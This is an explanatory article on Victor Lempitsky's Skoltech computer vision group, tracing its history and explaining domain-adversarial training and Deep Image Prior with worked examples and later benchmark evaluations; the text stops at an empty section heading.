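# Victor Lempitsky's computer vision group at Skoltech: domain-adversarial training, Deep Image Prior and the Samsung AI Center in Moscow

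## The group, its people and the ideas its work relies on

Victor Lempitsky led the computer vision group at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), a graduate university on the edge of Moscow, from the early 2010s until 2022. Computer vision is the part of computer science concerned with extracting information from images and, increasingly, making them. The group is known mostly for two methods. Domain-adversarial training, from 2014–2015, is designed to keep a model accurate when its data change. Deep Image Prior, from 2017, restores damaged images using a network that was given no training images. From 2018, the group did much of its work jointly with Samsung's AI centre in Moscow.

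Skoltech's *Publications*, the computer vision group's own selected list, has nearly seventy entries from 2012 to 2021. None is about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. But in its work on images, the group studied two technical questions that also matter for AI safety. The first is what happens to a trained model when its data stop resembling the data it learned from, which matters because people test AI systems under one set of conditions and then use them under others. The second is how much a network's structure builds in assumptions about the world before any training, since some of a system's behaviour may come from its design and not from its data.

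### Skoltech, and how Lempitsky got there

According to Skoltech's report on its first two years, nine Russian institutions founded the university on 25 October 2011, and it signed an agreement with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the next day. The MIT News article *Skolkovo Foundation and MIT to collaborate on developing the Skolkovo Institute* described a three-year collaboration to develop a graduate research university with programmes in energy, biomedicine, information technology, space and nuclear science. MIT helped choose professors and students, design courses and plan the campus. Skoltech had no bachelor's programmes. Its first twenty master's students began in 2012, and its doctoral programme, which opened in the summer of 2013, had nine students by that September.

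Skoltech was founded partly to bring Russian scientists home. Four years later, The Moscow Times reported in *Skoltech Strives to Repatriate Russia's Lost Scientific Talent* that it had some 60 professors. Skoltech's president, Edward Crawley, said about 60% of the faculty were returned emigrants.

Lempitsky was among the first hires. Ronell's *Skolkovo Tech*, a set of MIT slides whose contents suggest a date of about mid-2012, lists him as new faculty with interests in computer vision, visual recognition and biomedical image analysis. He had studied mathematics at Moscow State University and received his doctorate there in 2007. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Victor Lempitsky*, his thesis was on 3D reconstruction with graph cuts. A graph cut treats the points of an image or a volume as linked nodes and divides them, for example into object and background, by cutting the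 set of links with the lowest total weight. According to his own page, *Victor Lempitsky*, he then worked at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, first as an intern and then as a postdoctoral researcher, at the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, and at the Russian search company Yandex as an expert in computer vision.

His papers from those years include *Fusion Moves for Markov Random Field Optimization* (2010), listed in Academic Influence's *Victor S. Lempitsky*. A Markov random field is a model in which the label of each pixel depends on the labels of its neighbours. In this kind of work, the researcher handwrites a formula that assigns penalties to implausible images, and a computer searches for the answer with the lowest total penalty. Deep learning mostly replaced the handwritten formula with a network fitted to data, and Lempitsky moved to it with the rest of the field. He also taught the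 deep learning course at Yandex's School of Data Analysis, according to the company's *Viktor Lempitsky*.

### What the group worked on

The group began working on image retrieval and indexing early and continued for years. The task is to find the images most like a given one among millions or billions, without comparing it with each of them. Artem Babenko co-authored nearly all of this work with Lempitsky, from *The Inverted Multi-Index* (2012) and *Neural Codes for Image Retrieval* (2014) to a 2016 paper on indexing collections of a billion items. Vadim Lebedev's papers were about making neural networks run faster. They include a 2015 paper that factorised a network's filters and *Fast ConvNets Using Group-wise Brain Damage* (2016).

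The group's biomedical work goes back to Lempitsky's collaboration with Carlos Arteta, Alison Noble and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford. The four published *Learning to Detect Cells Using Non-overlapping Extremal Regions* in 2012, then developed a method for the harder case of overlapping objects. TASS reported in *Skoltech researcher finds method for improved object detection in microscopy images* that the later method could also cope with noisy images. Finding cells, colonies and nuclei is a routine step in many biological experiments.

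Around the middle of the 2010s the group shifted from recognising images to making them, and Lempitsky explained why in his talks. In a December 2016 lecture, *Глубокие нейросети со структурированным выводом* ("Deep neural networks with structured output"), he compared a classifier's chances of getting twelve images right in a row in 2006 and 2014. At 60% accuracy, his figure for 2006, the chance is about 0.2%. At 98.9%, his figure for 2014, it is 87.5%. Networks had become nearly as reliable as human vision at labelling images, but his slide still had a question mark for generating an image from a label. His April 2016 talk in Moscow, *Синтез изображений с помощью глубоких нейросетей* ("Image synthesis with deep neural networks"), was announced with the question of whether networks could displace the classical methods of computer graphics. He listed "Fun" first among his reasons for synthesising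 images, ahead of understanding how networks work or fail to.

Gaze correction was the first practical case. On a video call, people look at the screen, not the camera, so they seem to avoid each other's eyes. *Learning To Look Up* (2015) and *DeepWarp* (2016) redirect the eyes in the picture. For each output pixel, the *DeepWarp* network predicts where in the input to take the colour from, and a later stage corrects the brightness. Lempitsky's slides show *DeepWarp* turning a gaze 15 degrees up or down.

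The group's work on texture synthesis reached far more people. In 2015 Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge showed how to make new images with the texture of a given sample by gradually adjusting the pixels until certain statistics matched those of the sample. *Texture Networks* (2016) trains a network once to produce such an image in a single pass. Ulyanov, its first author, says this is 500 times faster. The lecture slides list 0.06 seconds per image, against about ten seconds for the older method to reach an equally good match, which makes it about 170 times faster. At either speed the method was fast enough for phone apps, and Prisma and Vinci used it to turn photographs into paintings.

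The group turned to three-dimensional scenes and human figures last. *Escape from Cells* (2017) presents a method for recognising 3D models represented as point clouds. Many more papers in this area followed after 2018, including *Textured Neural Avatars* (2019) and *Neural Point-Based Graphics* (2020).

In a 2022 interview for Synthesis AI's *AI Interviews*, Lempitsky recalled a small project from 2016 on person re-identification, which means recognising the same person across different surveillance cameras. He and a doctoral student dropped it after about a year. He did not give ethics as the reason, but he said it was the only case where he slept "slightly better because my work did not make an impact". He thought the technology would probably make strong democracies safer and authoritarian states considerably worse. He believed nobody could stop the research, so the remedy was better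 political institutions.

### The students

Three doctoral students did much of the work on the papers that made the group known. Yaroslav Ganin was at Skoltech by September 2013, in the first months of its doctoral programme. In the university's report, he praised the supervision and the chance to do research without earning a living on the side, and called the choice a "no-brainer". He was the first author of both papers on domain-adversarial training and of *DeepWarp*. He later earned a doctorate from the Université de Montréal, according to The Org's *Yaroslav Ganin*.

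Dmitry Ulyanov was supervised by Lempitsky and Andrea Vedaldi of Oxford, who both co-wrote the texture papers and Deep Image Prior, his best-known work, with him. Egor Zakharov, who came later, shared first authorship of a 2018 paper on altering images with Diana Sungatullina. He then turned to animating human heads, work that dates from the Samsung years. His conference biography, *Egor Zakharov*, lists his interests as 3D reconstruction and image animation.

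### How a convolutional network learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training means choosing the weights so that the formula gives good answers on examples. One needs a measure of how bad the answers are, the loss $E$, and a way to lower it. Gradient descent is the usual way: work out in which direction each weight would raise the loss, and move it a little in the opposite direction,

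$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha \, \nabla E(w_t),$$

where $\nabla E$, the gradient, is the slope of the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size. Take a model with one weight, which predicts $w \times x$. The example has $x = 2$ and the right answer 10, and the weight starts at 3. The prediction is 6 and the squared error is 16. The slope of that error with respect to $w$ is $2 \times (6 - 10) \times 2 = -16$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the weight rises by 0.8 to 3.8, the prediction becomes 7.6, and the error falls to 5.76. Repeat this and the weight settles near 5. Real training does the same with millions of weights or more, and on a small batch of examples at a time. The main reason for batches, according to Lempitsky, is that modern chips do many calculations in parallel.

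Backpropagation computes the slope for every weight when the formula has many layers. The same model can be split into two layers, the first multiplying $x$ by a weight $a = 3$ and the second multiplying the result by $b = 1$. An input of 2 becomes 6 after the first layer and stays 6 after the second. Backpropagation then works from the output back to the input. The error changes at a rate of $2 \times (6 - 10) = -8$ with respect to the final output. Multiplying this rate by the second layer's input gives the slope for $b$, $-8 \times 6 = -48$. Multiplying it by $b$ instead gives $-8$, which is passed back to the first layer and multiplied by $x$ to give the slope for $a$, $-16$, the same slope as before. This is the chain rule from calculus, which Lempitsky credits on his slide to Leibniz and L'Hôpital in 1696.

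In software, a layer has one rule for processing the numbers going forward and another for processing the slopes coming back. A programmer can write a second rule that isn't the true derivative of the first, and domain-adversarial training does this.

The group used convolutional networks for nearly everything. In *Introduction to convolutional neural networks*, Lempitskii (another spelling of Lempitsky) (2016) defined them as compound functions with many tunable parameters, built from a certain set of simple functions and applied to arrays such as images. The most important simple function is the convolution, which slides one small filter across the whole image. If a row of pixels has brightness 5, 5, 5, 9, 9 and the filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, the output is 0, 0, 4, 0, with zeros where the brightness is constant and a 4 at the edge. Training sets the numbers in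 the filter, but by using convolution the designer has already assumed that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

Those strong assumptions greatly reduce the number of weights a network needs. Connecting every pixel of a 200-by-200 image to every pixel of another image that size takes 1.6 billion weights, while a 3-by-3 filter takes nine. Deep Image Prior tests how much the assumptions can achieve without any training data.

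A network's features are the numbers its layers compute from an input, which it uses to make its prediction. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and hardly any of them alone indicates whether the picture shows a cat. After several layers, a network might have a few hundred numbers left, one of which is high when the picture contains pointed ears, though most features have no such simple description. The last part of the network needs only these numbers to decide between cat and dog. It helps to think of a network as two machines in a row, one that turns images into features and one that turns features into labels, because the first can then be changed without changing the second.

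### Changed data and competing networks

All of this works on the examples used in training, and on others like them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. A release on Ganin's work, Skoltech's *Computer Vision Group members propose a new transfer learning method* (2015), describes a simple case in which a model learns to recognise objects in labelled pictures from the internet and is then used on webcam images. The objects are the same, but the lighting, sharpness and backgrounds differ. If most of the mugs in the internet pictures stood on a white background, the model may have learned to rely on the white, and it will do worse on a mug on a cluttered desk. Testing it on more internet pictures would not reveal this.

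Researchers often knowingly train a model on data that differs from the data it must work on. Lempitsky pointed out that labels are scarce for medical images, unusual cameras, video and anything that needs an expert to annotate it, so people borrow labelled data from a neighbouring field or generate it with computer graphics. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2015) call the labelled data the source domain and the data on which the model must work the target domain. Unsupervised domain adaptation is training for the target when only the source has labels. The target might be, for example, a large set of unlabelled webcam pictures.

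The remaining idea is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives either a real image $x$ or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. They train against each other on a single quantity, which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers:

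$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Adversarial training is easier to follow with single numbers than with images. Suppose the real data are people's heights, scattered around 170 centimetres, and the generator starts by producing numbers around 100. The discriminator soon learns to classify anything above 135 as real. The slope of its output gives the direction in which to adjust the generator, so the generated numbers rise, the discriminator has to move its threshold, and the process repeats. If all goes well, the two sets of numbers eventually overlap completely, and the discriminator can do no better than give every number a 50% probability of being real.

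GAN training often goes less well. A generator can settle on a narrow range of convincing outputs, such as heights between 169 and 171, and miss the rest. In 2022 Lempitsky told Synthesis AI that GANs still had limited diversity, even when their faces were realistic. There was also no good automatic way to score the results. His 2016 slides list this as an open problem and give a study with human viewers as the ultimate measure.

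## Domain-adversarial training, 2014 to 2016, and how it has held up

A GAN trains a generator against a discriminator that tries to distinguish real images from generated ones. Ganin and Lempitsky similarly trained a feature extractor against a classifier that tries to distinguish two domains by their features. If no classifier can tell from a picture's features whether it came from the internet or from a webcam, a label predictor trained on internet pictures gets the same kind of input from the webcam and, with luck, will be about as accurate there. The main dispute about the method became how much that accuracy depends on luck.

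### Three networks and a reversed gradient

The model has three parts. A feature extractor $G_f$ passes features to a label predictor $G_y$, and together they form an ordinary network. A domain classifier $G_d$ uses the same features to predict the domain, 0 for source and 1 for target. Each training batch has 128 images, half labeled source images and half unlabeled target images. After training, the user discards the domain classifier.

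Write $\theta_f$, $\theta_y$ and $\theta_d$ for the weights of the three parts, $L_y^i$ for the label loss on example $i$ and $L_d^i$ for the domain loss. The objective is

$$E(\theta_f, \theta_y, \theta_d) = \sum_{i:\, d_i = 0} L_y^i(\theta_f, \theta_y) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_d^i(\theta_f, \theta_d).$$

The first sum covers only source examples ($d_i = 0$), because only they have labels. The second covers all $N$ examples from both domains, because the domain classifier needs both to learn to tell them apart. Training looks for a saddle point, where $\theta_f$ and $\theta_y$ minimise $E$ while $\theta_d$ maximises it. Because the domain loss has a minus sign, maximising $E$ over $\theta_d$ makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible, while minimising $E$ over $\theta_f$ pushes the features to predict the labels and reveal as little as possible about the domain. $\lambda$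 sets the balance between these two aims.

With a step size $\mu$, the three updates are

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu \, \nabla_{\theta_f}\big(L_y^i - \lambda L_d^i\big), \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu \, \nabla_{\theta_y} L_y^i, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu \, \nabla_{\theta_d} L_d^i.$$

The second and third are plain gradient descent, and so is the first except for the minus sign before $\lambda$. With a plus sign, training would push the features of the two domains apart.

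Standard software doesn't provide that minus sign, so Ganin and Lempitsky put a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass. No real function has both properties. The layer has no weights and can be added to almost any network trained by backpropagation.

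A model with one weight in each part shows the effect. The feature is $f = wx$, and the domain classifier computes the probability $1/(1 + e^{-uf})$ that the input comes from the target domain. If $w = 1$, $u = 0.5$ and a target image has $x = 2$, the feature is 2 and the probability is 0.73. The slope of the logistic loss is −0.54 for $u$ and −0.27 for $w$. With a step size of 0.5, $u$ rises to 0.77, which improves the domain classifier. Without reversal, $w$ would also rise, to 1.13, and the feature would become 2.27. The old domain classifier, with $u = 0.5$, would then give a probability of 0.76. With reversal and $\lambda = 1$, $w$ falls to 0.87 and the feature to 1.73. The old classifier then gives a probability of 0.70, so the image is slightly harder to identify as a target image.

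This image has no label, so it affects $w$ only through the domain loss. A source image also affects $w$ through the label loss. If the label loss has a slope of −0.40 and the domain loss a slope of −0.27, reversal changes the domain slope to +0.27, and the two add up to −0.13. The weight still moves in the direction that reduces the label loss, but more slowly.

Early in training the domain classifier is nearly random and its slopes are mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raise $\lambda$ gradually,

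$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training, 0.76 after a fifth and 0.99 at the halfway point. A tenth of the way in, the weight in the example would fall by 0.06 instead of 0.13. They did not tune this schedule.

Lempitsky told Synthesis AI that he and Ganin learned of the GAN paper halfway through the project, after settling on the language of gradient reversal, and perhaps explained the connection less clearly than they should have. He considers the difference between the two approaches "not a big deal". He thinks GANs did not adopt the gradient reversal layer mainly because modern GANs give the generator and the discriminator slightly different objectives, whereas reversal reuses the gradient of a single shared loss. Ganin and Lempitsky had tried a GAN-style pair of losses themselves,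 and reported in an appendix to their February 2015 preprint that they saw no significant improvement.

### The bound behind the method

Hana Ajakan and colleagues at Université Laval in Quebec had independently developed a very similar idea for networks with one hidden layer and tested it on product reviews. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) merged the two projects and appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2016. Ajakan's group contributed the name DANN and most of the theory.

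The theory starts from work by Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who asked how far a classifier's error on the target can exceed its error on the source. Take a family $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers and measure how well its best member can separate the two domains. Computing this distance exactly is usually too hard, so in practice one trains a classifier to tell source from target, records its error rate $\varepsilon$ on fresh examples, and uses the proxy distance

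$$\hat{d} = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

A classifier that does no better than a coin toss has $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and the distance is 0. An error of 5% gives 1.8, and perfect separation gives 2. The bound on the target error $R_T$ of any classifier $\eta$ in the family is then, leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow,

$$R_T(\eta) \le R_S(\eta) + \hat{d}_{\mathcal{H}}(S, T) + \beta.$$

Here $R_S$ is the source error, and $\beta$ is at least the lowest combined error on both domains that any single classifier in the family can reach.

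The label loss lowers the first term and the reversed domain loss lowers the second. Training can't control $\beta$, because measuring it requires target labels. If the two domains need contradictory rules, $\beta$ is large and the bound doesn't guarantee low error on the target domain.

The journal paper already contains a hint that accuracy across domains depends on more than the distance between them. An earlier technique for learning noise-resistant features had improved this accuracy, although its features made the domains easier to tell apart than the raw data did. Adding domain-adversarial training reduced the distance and raised accuracy further on most tasks.

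### The original experiments

Ganin and Lempitsky compared each adapted network with a lower and an upper reference: the same network trained on the source alone, and one trained on the target with its labels revealed. The conference and journal versions give identical figures for the digit and traffic-sign tasks:

| Source → target | Source only | With DANN | Trained on target labels | Share of gap closed |
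|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and MNIST-M blends them with patches of colour photographs. SVHN consists of house numbers photographed from the street. For MNIST-M, the papers give the share of the gap closed as 52.9%, but the accuracies they report work out to 56%. In the preprint, MNIST-M accuracy rises from 57.5% to 81.5%, with an upper limit of 98.9%. People still quote these figures, though the gain is 24 points in both versions.

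The experiment with synthetic numbers is the most useful case in practice. Ganin and Lempitsky generated about 500,000 images from Windows fonts, which needed no manual labelling, and their adapted network came within about one percentage point of the accuracy of a network trained on real labelled photographs. But a network trained only on the synthetic images, without adaptation, already reached 86.7%, so there was little left to gain.

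The method failed in the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN. The unadapted network got about 25% right, and adaptation did not improve on that. The researchers attributed the failure to MNIST's lack of variety. SVHN contains many kinds of digits, so a network trained on it already produces overlapping features for the two datasets, while a network trained on MNIST keeps them far apart. This is a drawback because adaptation is most needed when the gap between domains is large.

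The Office dataset has pictures of 31 kinds of everyday objects from Amazon, a digital SLR camera and a webcam. Domain-adversarial training raised accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% when adapting from Amazon to webcam pictures, but only from 96.1% to 96.4% for SLR to webcam and from 97.8% to 99.2% for webcam to SLR. Its lead on the Amazon-to-webcam task shrank between versions of the paper, as the accuracy listed for the best rival, a method called DAN, rose from 64.5% in the conference version to 68.5% in the journal version.

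The gains on text were far smaller. Ganin and colleagues classified Amazon reviews of one product category, such as kitchen appliances, as positive or negative after training on another, such as books. Over twelve pairs of categories, DANN averaged 76.3% accuracy and the same network without adaptation averaged 76.1%. From a statistical test, they estimated an 87% probability that DANN was really better. The journal paper also reported improvements on all eight pairs of datasets for matching pedestrians across surveillance cameras, a line of work Lempitsky soon dropped.

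### When matching features is not enough

A feature extractor that outputs 7 for every image makes two domains indistinguishable, but the label loss rules it out because nobody can classify source images from a constant. Even so, matched features and a low source error do not together guarantee a low error on the target domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed this with a one-dimensional example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*.

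Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 belong to class 1, the rest to class 0. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 belong to class 1, the rest to class 0. The rule "class 1 if the input is between −0.5 and 1.5" is therefore correct on both domains. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains end up spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no domain classifier can do better than chance. A label predictor can learn without error that source features above 0.5 mean class 1, but it will then get every target example wrong, because target features above 0.5 mean class 0. For example, a source input of −0.3, which is class 1, and a target input of 1.7, which is class 0, both become 0.7.

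The distance term in the bound has fallen to zero, but $\beta$ has risen from 0 to 1. The features caused this rise, since a perfect joint rule existed before the shift. Another extractor could have subtracted each target input from 2 instead, which would match the domains equally well and get every target label right. Both extractors score the same on the training objective, and unlabelled target data cannot be used to choose between them.

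This may matter less in practice, because real networks start from features in which target mugs already look more like source mugs than like source keyboards. But even with such features, matching the domains causes errors when their class proportions differ. Suppose half of the source images show cats and 90% of the target images do. If the features match perfectly, the network must predict "cat" equally often in both domains. A network with no errors on the source predicts it for half of the target images, so at least 40% of its target predictions are wrong. Zhao and colleagues proved a general version: with perfectly matched features, the errors on the two domains add up to at least half the squared Jensen–Shannon distance between their class proportions, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, from 0 to 1. This bound is loose, giving about 7% in the cat example, where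 simple counting gives 40%.

They also trained DANNs on pairs of digit datasets with different class proportions. Target accuracy rose sharply within ten iterations, then slowly declined while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because ordinary overfitting may explain part of the decline. Ganin and Lempitsky had seen a similar but mild decline on the Office dataset, and it became much more apparent when they switched off the domain classifier.

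The most common reply is to match the domains class by class. The conditional domain-adversarial network (CDAN), which Mingsheng Long and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this by giving the domain classifier the predicted class along with the features. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (2025), a review of methods for monitoring bridges and buildings, describes it as a way to make the matching more effective. But the target classes are predictions, and CDAN helps when most of the early ones are right. In Zhao's example, the predictor confidently assigns class 1 to the wrong half of the target, each predicted class then matches its source counterpart exactly, and CDAN has no mismatch to correct.

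*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Deep Neural-Network* (2023) describes a proposal by Petar Stojanov and colleagues to use a separate encoding function for each domain, which gives more freedom in how to match the domains. The argument from class proportions still applies, because Zhao and colleagues had already extended it to separate encoders. They advised matching the class proportions across domains as well, but left open when this is possible without target labels.

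### Later comparisons

Large controlled tests came in 2020 and 2021. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets, and trained 45,900 networks on it. Plain training averaged 67.0% accuracy, DANN 66.4% and a class-by-class version of DANN 66.1%. None of the nine methods beat plain training by more than a percentage point. Unlike in DANN's original use, the networks in DomainBed learn from several source domains and see no images from the target, even unlabelled ones, so DANN can match the sources only with each other. The result is evidence against DANN as a general recipe for robustness, but it provides little evidence about its original use.

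*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) added unlabelled data to a collection of realistic distribution shifts and trained DANN's domain classifier to separate labelled from unlabelled examples. It left DANN out for a set of online comments because the labelled and unlabelled comments came from the same distribution, so there was no shift between them to remove.

The fairest test of the original task is by Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They suspected that researchers had been copying old DANN scores from paper to paper without rerunning the method. On the tasks with the widest gaps, papers from 2021 put the best new method 15.7 points ahead of DANN on Office-31 and 20.3 points ahead on Office-Home, a larger set of the same kind. Musgrave and colleagues reran everything with an equal search for good settings, and the widest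 gaps shrank to 5.6 and 7.9 points. Their average accuracies were:

| Target data | Source only | DANN | CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M | 57.7% | 93.8% | 88.1% |
| Office-31 (6 tasks) | 81.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| Office-Home (12 tasks) | 62.6% | 65.7% | 66.0% |

DANN held up well against its successors, including the one meant to repair its main theoretical flaw, and it scored much higher on MNIST-M than in 2015. But these scores depend on settings chosen using target labels, which are assumed to be unavailable. When Musgrave and colleagues chose DANN's settings without them, it lost between 5.5 and 11.5 points on average, depending on the selection method. That is at least as much as it had gained on Office-31. Of 35 papers with public code, 30 used all the target labels to select their models, and several of those described a different procedure in the text.

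Ganin and Lempitsky had seen the difficulty and suggested watching for a low source error together with a high domain-classifier error, a combination that usually accompanied successful adaptation in their experiments. In Zhao's example, the source error is zero and the domain classifier does no better than chance, but every target prediction is wrong.

Lempitsky said in early 2022 that the approach works "somewhat but without miracles" on both large and small images. He said it usually beats a network without adaptation "quite confidently" but doesn't close the gap between domains. His assessment fits the results with well-chosen settings, but it is generous about what a user without target labels can expect.

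### Use in 2025 and 2026

The method is now most visible outside mainstream computer vision, in fields where labels are hard to obtain and instruments differ. *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025), a review, finds that it is widely used to estimate how long a jet engine will last. *Bridging simulation and reality in subsurface radar-based sensing* (2025) uses it to adapt a model trained on simulated radar signals to real ones. *International Multi-Centre Validation of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Precise Discrimination* (2026) applies it to retinal scans so that a classifier of normal and abnormal development will work on a different scanner.

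*Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026) uses the 2016 version without additions, because a simple method makes it easier to trace differences in performance to the X-ray collections. It reports the best score on the target at any point in training. That suits its question, but the score is again an upper limit that a hospital without labels could not count on reaching.

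Elsewhere DANN serves as a baseline for newer methods, which do not always beat it. *EmoPhone* (2026), a dataset for recognising emotions from phones and wearable sensors, calls it the standard adversarial baseline. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) trains networks on Office-31 from random weights. Average accuracy over the six tasks is 15% for both plain training and CDAN, 25% for the newly proposed method and 29% for DANN. DANN leads because of the two easy tasks between SLR and webcam pictures, and the new method is more accurate on the other four.

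The same results suggest that pre-training helps more than domain-adversarial training. Musgrave and colleagues' source-only networks scored 81% on Office-31 without adaptation because they had first been trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. The two experiments differ in other ways, but those differences hardly account for a gap of 66 points, and DANN added 14 points in one and 5 in the other. *PAS* (2026), a paper on predicting how well adaptation will work before it is done, cites experiments from 2022 in which the best pre-trained networks beat the best adaptation methods without seeing the target domain.

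## Deep Image Prior, 2017 to 2020, and how it has held up

In *Deep Image Prior* (2017), Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky repaired images with a network that had processed no image except the damaged one. Their result challenged the belief, held by most researchers at the time, that neural networks were good at repairing images because they had learned from many photographs what a clean one looks like.

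Other researchers had just shown that a network which generalises well when trained on correct labels can also memorise random ones. The ability to learn alone therefore doesn't explain why a network does well on new data, and Ulyanov and his co-authors argued that its structure must also suit the data. A network's built-in tendency towards some solutions over others is called an inductive bias. "Deep Image Prior" appeared at a conference in 2018, and a journal version followed in 2020.

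### Fitting a network to one damaged image

Restoring an image is an inverse problem, which means recovering an original from the result of some process, such as shrinking or adding noise. Usually many originals could have produced the same result. If a program shrinks a photograph fourfold in each direction by averaging, each pixel in the small image is the average of sixteen in the original. A brightness of 100 could come from sixteen pixels of 100, or from eight of 80 and eight of 120.

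The classical way to choose among them is to add a regularizer $R(x)$, a penalty for implausible images, to a data term $E(x; x_0)$, which measures how far a candidate image $x$ disagrees with the damaged image $x_0$:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; E(x; x_0) + R(x).$$

Total variation, a common regularizer, adds up the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, so it would favour the sixteen equal pixels. It is an image prior written by hand, like the penalties in Lempitsky's early work. Deep Image Prior drops $R$ and instead requires the image to be the output of a convolutional network $f$ with weights $\theta$ and input $z$:

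$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; E(f_\theta(z); x_0), \qquad x^* = f_{\theta^*}(z).$$

The input $z$ is a block of random numbers that normally stays fixed. The roughly two million weights also start at random. At each step the program computes the output image, measures its mismatch with the damaged one and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The output after a set number of steps is the restored image. The weights are not reused, because the next image needs a fresh fit.

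Only the data term changes from task to task. For denoising, super-resolution (enlarging an image) and inpainting (filling in missing pixels), it is respectively

$$\|x - x_0\|^2, \qquad \|d(x) - x_0\|^2, \qquad \|(x - x_0) \odot m\|^2.$$

Here $d$ shrinks the candidate to the size of the small image, and the mask $m$ is 1 for known pixels and 0 for missing ones. Inpainting shows the network's contribution most clearly. Adjusting the pixels directly would leave the missing ones unchanged, because they don't affect the data term. In a network the same filters produce every part of the image, so a change that improves the known pixels also alters the missing ones.

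### Why the fitting has to stop

The network's two million weights are enough to reproduce almost any image, including noise. In denoising, an exact copy of the noisy image reduces the error to zero. Ulyanov and colleagues therefore measured how fast the network fits a natural photograph, the same photograph with noise added, the same photograph with its pixels randomly scrambled, and pure white noise. The error fell quickly for the first two and much more slowly for the other two. Scrambling keeps every colour value, so the difference must come from how the pixels are arranged. When the network is fitted to a noisy photograph, its output comes close to the clean photograph before it reproduces the noise.

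Ulyanov and colleagues' JPEG example shows the same thing on a single picture. JPEG compression leaves square blocks, and halos around edges. They used the plain denoising data term, which does not model JPEG compression. After 2,400 steps the output had most of the picture without the blocks and halos, but after 50,000 it had reproduced the damage too. Fitting the damage also lowers the data term, so its value can't be used to choose the best step.

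### The original results

The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, measured in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where 255 is the highest brightness and MSE is the mean squared error per pixel. Noise of strength 25 has a standard deviation of 25 brightness levels, so its MSE is 625. Since $255^2 / 625$ is about 104, the noisy image scores about 20.2 dB. Each gain of 3 dB halves the squared error.

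On nine colour photographs with this noise, the method reached 29.22 dB after 1,800 steps. Averaging the outputs of the last steps raised this to 30.43, and also averaging over two separate runs raised it to 31.00. CBM3D, a hand-designed method that groups similar patches of the image and filters them together, scored 31.42. With averaging, the untrained network therefore came close to one of the best methods that use no training. Its score without averaging was below the 30.26 of non-local means, an older and simpler patch method.

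In fourfold super-resolution, Deep Image Prior had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 29.90 dB on Set5 and 27.00 dB on Set14, two small standard image collections. Bicubic interpolation, which computes new pixels from smooth curves through their neighbours, scored 28.43 and 26.05, and the trained network SRResNet scored 32.10 and 28.53. Ulyanov and colleagues wrote that their images seem to close most of the visible gap between bicubic interpolation and the trained network, but they close about 40% of the gap in PSNR.

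Deep Image Prior had its clearest win in inpainting. With half the pixels missing at random, it beat a then-recent technique based on convolutional sparse coding on all eleven test images, averaging 33.48 dB against 31.19 dB. It could also fill some large holes by continuing the surrounding texture, but its creators did not expect it to fill in a missing face, because that requires knowledge of faces. LaMa, a later inpainting model from the Samsung period, gets such knowledge from training.

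They also admitted that each image took several minutes on a graphics processor, that trained networks still did better at super-resolution, and that large-hole inpainting was sensitive to the step size. Deeper networks filled holes better, but skip connections, which pass early results directly to later layers, did serious harm in this task, although the default network had them. So while the method learns no weights from example images, a person who has seen what works still has to choose the network and its settings. *On the Dataless Training of Neural Networks*, a 2025 survey, describes the original results more modestly, as better than a few baselines such as bicubic interpolation but slow and prone to overfitting.

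### Looking inside a trained classifier

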